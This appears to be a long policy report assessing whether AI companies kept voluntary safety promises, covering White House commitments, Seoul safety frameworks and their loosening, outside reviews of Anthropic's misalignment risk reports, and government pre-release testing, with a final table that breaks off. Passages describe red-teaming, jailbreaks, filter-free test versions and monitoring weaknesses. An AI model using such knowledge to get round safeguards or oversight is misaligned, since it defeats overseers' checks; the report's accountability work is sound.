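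### What the companies promised

In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, and have outside experts do so too (a practice called red-teaming), with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-replication and social harms such as bias;
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
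3. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model);
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-made sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, what people should and should not use them for, and the results of safety tests;
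7. do research on risks to society, and protect privacy and children;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students and workers to benefit from AI.

Under a scope clause in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and several other models as examples of that frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concluded that the commitments would cover only the next generation of models. The promise to red-team new models therefore did not apply to any product on the market when the companies signed. A company could also have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing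 it and without breaking the promise.

The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), moved the threshold to cover models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself had produced. This change was sensible for the new signatories, because few of them were competing with GPT-4 and some might never have built a model that the July wording covered.

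In both versions, the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

### The reviews of 2024

A year after the first signatures, MIT Technology Review looked at what the companies had done. According to FedScoop's summary, it found progress on red-teaming, security, watermarking and research into risks to society, but less on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report flaws.

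Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical, and drew on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), but these excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The promise was so vague that such bounties arguably still complied with it. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models, which Stein-Perlman considered a breach.

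The commitments were specific about self-replication, so a failure was easier to identify. Companies promised to give significant attention to whether a model could copy itself, but neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test for this. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could hack autonomously, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the launch was safe. A company can therefore run the promised tests badly, and outsiders would seldom find out, because the companies published too little about their red-teaming to show what they had looked for.

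### Thirty yes-or-no questions

These reviews relied on interviews and on the companies' own answers. The first systematic scoring was *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the text turned into a yes-or-no question. They then looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and policies, and left out leaks and press reports. They searched by hand and with a script that put each question to Perplexity, an AI search engine.

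Two of the four team members independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people who each said yes to about half the questions at random would agree half the time, so the final scores depended quite a lot on the discussions. The scorers mostly blamed their disagreements on the vague wording of the promises.

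Anthropic's score on the protection of model weights shows how the method works. This promise has three indicators:

- *Does the company protect the weights themselves, beyond its general computer security?* Yes. Anthropic had written that it was introducing measures specifically to protect weights, among them controls that require two people to approve an action.
- *Does it have a programme to detect insider threats?* Yes. Anthropic mentioned one in its safety framework.
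- *Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it for their job?* No. Anthropic described tools for managing access, but did not state that it used them to restrict access to the weights.

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, on this promise. It may well have restricted access to its weights, but the scorers gave credit only if a published sentence said so. Across all eight promises, Anthropic scored 24 out of 30, or 80%.

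| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | – |

The 16 companies' average score is 52% in the abstract on the journal's website, 54% in the paper's own abstract, and 53% in its main text. No company had a perfect score.

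The early signatories did much better than the later ones. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains this, since both groups had more than 15 months. They suggest that the first seven companies' business practices already fitted the promises better. Inflection's result supports this, because it signed in July 2023 but scored like the September group. The other six early signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the remaining ten companies. Forum membership itself earned a company two of the 30 points, which explains at most 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups. A company's score seems to depend more on whether it was a large developer of frontier models than on when it signed.

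Companies did best where publishing was also good for business. All 16 described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses that they prohibited or advised against. Only five published evaluations of severe risks such as help with weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. All four indicators belong to the promise on public reporting, so its 64% average does not show the large gap between how often companies advertised their models and how often they disclosed the dangers.

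Companies also scored poorly on red-teaming, averaging 35%, and on outside reporting of flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks listed in the red-teaming promise. They were also the only companies with a standing arrangement to give the government non-public information about their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights. According to the paper's introduction, the average score was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. These scores are worrying if they reflect the companies' real security, since most other safeguards stop working once someone has stolen a model. But this may also be the promise that companies have the best reason not to discuss in public.

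### Does silence mean a broken promise?

A company that didn't disclose what it had done got the same zero as one that had done nothing. Some companies' replies to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, show how much this could matter. In December 2024 the centre asked signatories what they had done about their promises, and later published the emails.

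Inflection scored zero on all three indicators for model weights. In the published emails, it wrote that it encrypted its weights and allowed only authorised staff who had passed extra background checks to handle them. Amazon scored zero for external red-teaming, but its reply, Schrantz (2025), described work with other companies on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and for deception by models. Both replies arrived in January 2025, after the study's cut-off date, so the scorers did not overlook them. Nobody has checked the claims, but if they are true, these zeros misrepresent what the companies did.

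Wang and colleagues answer that the companies controlled their own scores, since they could decide what to publish. They concede that full openness about security could itself weaken security. But each of the three indicators for weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much danger. This is a fair answer about whether the companies were accountable, but a government that wants to know whether a rival state could steal a model would need to inspect the companies or have an auditor do it.

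The replies also show how companies assess themselves when they choose the evidence. Google addressed all eight promises. As evidence of information sharing, it cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, which are themselves promises. Inflection wrote that it planned to publish regular reports on its systems, a year and a half after it had promised to report publicly. Microsoft received questions about the White House promises and a separate accord on elections, and it answered only the ones about elections.

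In February 2024, 27 companies signed that accord in Munich, pledging to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center assessed how they performed on the accord, so its ratings do not directly measure whether companies kept their White House promises. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared what the companies reported on three occasions: in response to a senator's inquiry, in an update for the accord's website and in response to the centre's own request, which only 12 companies answered. On average, the reports covered about two thirds of the accord's eight commitments. Many companies fell short even though the centre assumed that everything they wrote was true, an assumption it explains in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

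### Promises that did not fit the company

Some signatories do not build frontier models. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, told the Brennan Center that most of the promises concerned foundation models (large general-purpose models) and that developing these was not the focus of its business. It wrote that it had signed in the spirit of contributing to AI safety.

The scorers were not always consistent in how they treated promises that did not apply to a company. Eight companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and each automatically got all four points for watermarking. This raised the watermarking average to 92%, though the promise would have ranked first anyway, because the eight companies that do build such models averaged 84%. Inflection got the automatic points even though it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system yet. But Palantir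 got no points for red-teaming, because it had published nothing about it.

The study scores Palantir in two different ways on the promise about model weights. The introduction lists it among the eleven companies with zero. The detailed score sheet gives it all three points because it does not develop frontier models, which leaves ten companies with zero and raises the average for that promise from 17% to the 23% given in the results section. The same three points raise Palantir's total from 37% to 47%.

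The Brennan Center handled such cases better in its review of the elections accord by marking them as not applicable. A similar correction to the White House scores, removing the 32 automatic points for watermarking, lowers the average only from 53% to 50%. Inflection's score falls more, from 37% to 27%.

Another problem is that Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not that model was powerful enough for the scope clause to apply. For Microsoft they used Phi-4, a small model that may not have been more powerful overall than GPT-4, in which case Microsoft had never promised to red-team it. The clause gives no test for comparing the power of two models, so it is hard to tell which of the 16 flagships it covered.

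The study treats the poor fit mainly as a fault in the promises. It recommends that governments write separate commitments for each company or kind of company. The White House partly did this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different services. The study also recommends that each promise state its goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it. The promise to protect children did neither. Meta earned the point for that promise by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scorers were strict about evidence, but they gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company did something else that worked against it.

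### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Some of the points were given for work that predates the promises, so the promises cannot have caused it. Meta got one point for a climate project with Carnegie Mellon University and another for a free course it developed with Georgia Tech, and the documents cited for both date from 2022. For Salesforce's point on protecting children, the scorers cited a document from 2019.

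The gap between early and late signatories raises the same doubt. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first seven companies scored well because their practices already suited the promises. If so, the commitments probably described much of what those companies were doing or planning, which would be unsurprising after eleven weeks of private talks with them. Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing".

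There are also signs that the promises changed what companies did. Later in 2023 Google extended its bug bounty to attacks on generative AI, which matched one of the terms of its earlier promise. It titled the announcement "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the promise led to the extension, because Google had a reason to present a business decision as a promise kept. Four of the signatories also founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised to set up or join such a body. The promise may have described a plan they already had.

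Transformer reported in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with the company's models. The study gave OpenAI full marks for outside reporting, saying the company had widened the bounty to include such problems. The scorers' source is an OpenAI document from 2023, which cannot show a change made after Transformer's article. Either Transformer and the scorers interpreted the same rules differently, or one of them is mistaken. If the study is mistaken, OpenAI, its highest-scoring company, did less to keep its promises than its 83% score implies.

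Wang and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of the promises. They suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did about each commitment, partly so that readers can see whether anything changed. The administration did not ask for such a report, or for a description of each company's practices on the day it signed. That description would be at least as useful, because readers could compare the report with it.

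### After January 2025

The promises that the Biden administration obtained remained in place after it left office, at least on paper. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments. There was no obvious way to do so, since only the companies could withdraw promises they had made.

Shortly before the change, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI gave a fairly clear yes, as did Nvidia, which said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that avoided the question. OpenAI said it would work with the new administration and pointed to posts in which Altman had congratulated Trump, while IBM opposed mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article gives no answer from the other seven. None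 of the companies said it was withdrawing, but a company that meant to keep its promises could easily have said so, and the two highest scorers did not.

Experts disagreed about what would happen next. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected companies to give compliance and safety lower priority because the federal government would put less pressure on them to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of these areas. There is little evidence to show who was right. Eight days after Trump's inauguration, Schrantz wrote that Amazon continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments".

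It is unclear whether the promises are still in force. They were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, but the text does not specify which government's regulations count. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act now cover some of the same issues, including risk assessment and incident reporting. A company could argue that these laws have replaced the matching promises, or equally well that only a federal rule would do so and all eight still apply.

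The companies' own publicity could matter in a dispute. For example, OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* lists all the promises, which could bring OpenAI's under the FTC's rules on deception. The FTC has brought no known case over the 2023 promises, and their vague wording would make one hard to win.

Nobody appears to have scored the 16 companies again in 2026. The most recent scores cover models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies have since replaced several times.

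## Did companies keep the promises made at the Seoul summit?

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 had no deadlines.

Four more companies signed later. By early 2026, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, two had published something narrower, and six had published nothing. Most signatories therefore kept the promise to publish. It is harder to establish whether they follow what they published, partly because several have since rewritten it.

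### What the companies agreed to

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but it is not publicly known who drafted which part. The governments were in effect asking the rest of the industry to publish safety frameworks, as three leading developers had already done. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one a few days before the Seoul summit. Before an earlier summit in November 2023, the UK government had also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

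In the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, companies promise to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. For example, a company might set a threshold at the point where a model can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon. It would also have to explain which safeguards would keep the risk acceptable and what it would do if a model reached the threshold. If no safeguards are good enough, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

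Under the text, companies were to set these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The law firm Freshfields reported that 27 countries and the European Union aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. They did not agree on any at the summit, so each company has used its own.

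### Who published a framework?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. It counted twelve in March 2025, a month after the deadline (METR, 2025), and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the companies that had not published one.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published in 2023 or 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver |
| Published in February 2025, shortly before the summit or as it opened | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
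| Published by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published nothing by early 2026 | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

xAI was the clearest case of lateness among the companies that did publish. Its February document was marked as a draft, and xAI planned to update it within three months but took until August.

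Three of the frameworks existed before the summit, so the promise cannot have caused them. But six companies published theirs within about a week of the deadline. Some of them might have written a framework eventually anyway, but they probably wouldn't all have published in the same week, so the timing is better evidence of government influence than most of what followed the White House promises.

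The six companies that published nothing suffered no obvious consequence. A few could argue that the commitments cover only frontier models, which they do not build. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework, so it may have one that the public can't read. Neither point excuses a company that promised to publish a framework by a certain date.

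### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that documentation would come later. It published a short model card about three weeks after the release and a fuller account at the end of April.

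On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through safety checks, including checks by UK AISI.

Google responded to a complaint mainly about disclosure by talking mainly about testing. At Seoul, companies promised to report publicly on what their models can do and to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing the risks. The text makes no exception for experimental releases, and people were already using the model. But it sets no deadline for documenting a particular model, so Google could publish weeks after release and still claim to have kept its word. I think the parliamentarians were right that Google's conduct defeated the purpose of the promise, but it is less clear that Google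 broke the promise's terms.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most recent detailed scoring comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

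A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Google DeepMind's framework, for example, scored 22% on identifying risks, 21% on analysing them, 27% on reducing them and 11% on governance, for an average of 20%.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices that others already use.

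These numbers are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and industries such as aviation had decades to develop their methods. The scores measure only what companies wrote. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on this benchmark, but another assessment, covering a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third.

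Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Companies typically wrote that they would avoid "severe" harm or keep risk "acceptable", without defining either term. Such a framework meets the Seoul deadline, but it hardly satisfies the requirement that people should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies kept the right to decide whether to pause development. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. It would be very difficult to show that a company had broken such a promise, even with full access to its records.

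### Looser second versions

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the versions.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside experts will test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
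| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | One threshold is a model that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates", with no number |
| Google DeepMind | No provision on competitors' risks | May justify a release by how little risk it adds to that from competitors |

xAI's draft also contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published the next month, no longer included them. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. It published a card in August.

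This sequence looks bad, but it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them. The document was a draft, and a company may find in testing that a threshold was in the wrong place. If that happened, xAI could have said so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording from either company. They caution that a company can simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. At least one change was stricter, since Google DeepMind's version 3.0 added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

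The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approaches, but the companies promised to disclose and explain any changes. A company that weakens its framework without explanation therefore breaks that promise, even if it was entitled to make the change.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change and explained it far more fully. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 framework that others imitated, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

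Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter measures are mostly in the recommendations, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
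- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

If Anthropic were instead in a close race with two companies, one careful and one careless, neither of the situations in which it has promised to wait would apply. A promise to pause would be hardest to keep in this kind of race, and perhaps most needed. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that does not commit it to pausing.

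Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the results no longer showed that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

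Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace of development. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023, when the company made the promise. Anthropic says its expectations of others changed after that. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and coordinate a response by the time its models became very dangerous, but they had not. This reason is plausible, but Anthropic also gains commercially from not having to stop, and it alone judged whether the reason was good enough.

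Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. That promise has no exception for a company whose competitors are reckless. But the clause on changing approaches refers to all the detailed commitments, apparently including this one. On that reading, Anthropic could stay within the text by explaining its reasons in public, so governments could not rely on the promise to make a company stop.

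### Can a company break a promise it is free to rewrite?

A company that writes its own threshold can keep its promise by changing the threshold. This can happen without the company intending it, because staff who have to choose between delaying an important product and revising the threshold will naturally look hard for problems with the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public history of its safety policy that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic 2026). The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes tests worse, which is probably true, but the change also made the company much less likely to miss the deadline again.

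In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of protection, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company applied that level to a model for the first time. The earlier wording might have been unrealistic, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding this just before the requirement took effect.

The usual reply is that frameworks have to change as knowledge does. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, acknowledges that best practices are still evolving. A fixed rule would preserve the mistakes of 2023, including those that make it too weak. Anthropic, for example, first treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but later concluded that the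 level of ability it had chosen did not require them. It has also added thresholds, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

This reply convinces me that companies should be allowed to revise their policies, but not that they alone should decide on the revisions. Outsiders have more reason to trust a revision if the company makes it well before a model approaches the threshold, explains it, and keeps the old version available. Anthropic is better than most at explaining its revisions and keeping old versions available. Its timing is less reassuring, because on 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, it wrote that confidently ruling out one of the thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

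A framework that a company is free to change is a poor guarantee to a government, but it can still improve the company's conduct by serving as an internal plan. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and they cost money and inconvenience some users.

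### METR tests Anthropic's conclusions

Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The company still decides how to measure its risks, but outside reviewers can publicly disagree with its assessment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

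The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing harmful aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

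Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This result is more worrying than the agreement on low risk implies, because the reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

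The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a company's allowing one critical review is weak evidence that it would allow a more damaging one. According to SaferAI's scoring, no company had committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

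A second review, on 5 November, directly addressed a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous risk report. Even with extensive access to non-public data, outside experts could not say with confidence whether the models had crossed the threshold.

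The public can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, was a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

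## Do governments get to test models before release?

British and American officials had early access to several of the leading models of 2026, but only because the companies agreed, and neither government's testers can keep a model off the market. Officials who test a model themselves do not have to rely on the company's policy documents or its chief executive's word, and they can warn the company about a problem in time to fix it.

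Pre-release testing is the most developed form of consultation with AI companies. It has written agreements and specialist staff, and in Britain the testers publish some of their results.

### From Bletchley Park to signed agreements

In November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments and leading companies would work together to test new models before and after release. He argued that companies should not "mark their own homework". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among the companies that took part. But the text setting out this plan was only the chair's summary of a discussion, and it did not specify which models the companies would hand over, when, or with what kind of access.

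In February 2024 UK AISI reported that it had begun testing models before their release. Two months later Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given it access to their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest models without pre-release testing by the institute. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The first technical results the institute published, in May, came from models already available to the public, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

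Anthropic did give UK AISI early access to its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released in June 2024. That August the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes had already agreed to test models together. They published joint results on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December, each a few weeks after the model came out.

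These agreements survived the change of administration that ended the homeland security board, perhaps because they gave officials something they could not get elsewhere. In May 2026, CAISI, the renamed US institute, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) called this a striking turn for a government that had promised light regulation.

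OpenAI and Anthropic had recently renegotiated their own agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. The announcement came one day after The New York Times reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review. The agreements must have taken more than a day to negotiate, but the companies may already have known that a mandatory review was possible.

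By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute assessed more than 30 systems in about two years. Both institutes also examine models that are already public, so neither figure counts only pre-release tests.

### How a test works

The company normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers send it tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists CAISI, UK AISI and a Microsoft team as outside testers. CAISI examined the model's hacking, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards against misuse. UK AISI covered the same areas and also tried to break through the safeguards.

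OpenAI offered its outside testers up to three levels of access:

- the model with its ordinary safety filters;
- the model with the filters switched off;
- a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests.

Testers need more than the ordinary product because its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers learn something about its safeguards but little about its hacking skills, which matter if a criminal later gets around the refusals or steals the model. SecureWorld reports that developers sometimes give CAISI models with reduced safeguards for this reason, though the Future of Life Institute does not specify which tester received which version.

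The longest continuous access any outside tester had to GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks. The testers worked on early checkpoints (versions saved during development), so the model customers received was not exactly the one they tested.

For example, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, by having it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of these simulations, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that nobody was defending the network.

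A result like this is more useful to an official than an executive's assurance that a model is "very capable". It shows roughly how far the model can get without help, and officials can compare it with results for other companies' models.

The company and the institute see the findings first. UK AISI publishes some of them, often after the model's release, but it is usually hard to tell what the institute recommended or which recommendations the company rejected.

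### Who has used the American review window?

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, set up a second American route to early testing. This one is centred on the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, instead of CAISI. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
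2. Officials measure its hacking abilities with a classified set of tests.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".

The process is voluntary throughout. A developer does not have to wait the full 30 days and may release the model before the evaluators finish. The tests for whether a model qualifies cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a biological weapon would apparently not qualify.

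Officials completed the detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could cut UK AISI off from the American models it was set up to test.

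Google confirmed that it gave American officials early access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time. It called the access voluntary when it announced the model, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The reported statement does not name the agency that received Argon or establish that the NSA had designated the model under the June order. Google was also releasing Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts at that point. The order's 30 days are supposed to come before such partners get access, so officials may have tested the model at the same time as the experts.

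Two cases from before the framework was ready are weaker evidence that companies use the window. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given officials early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini reported. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* calls that summer's arrangements an "ad-hoc review regime".

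The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part in the process. But a company can attend meetings and read the framework without submitting a model.

### The tests of 2026

The table covers leading models from five companies. A blank cell marks missing information and does not mean that no test took place.

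| Model | Government access before release? | By whom | For how long | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | UK AISI | | |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | UK AISI | | |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | | | | Strengthened security, after the US had forced both models offline |
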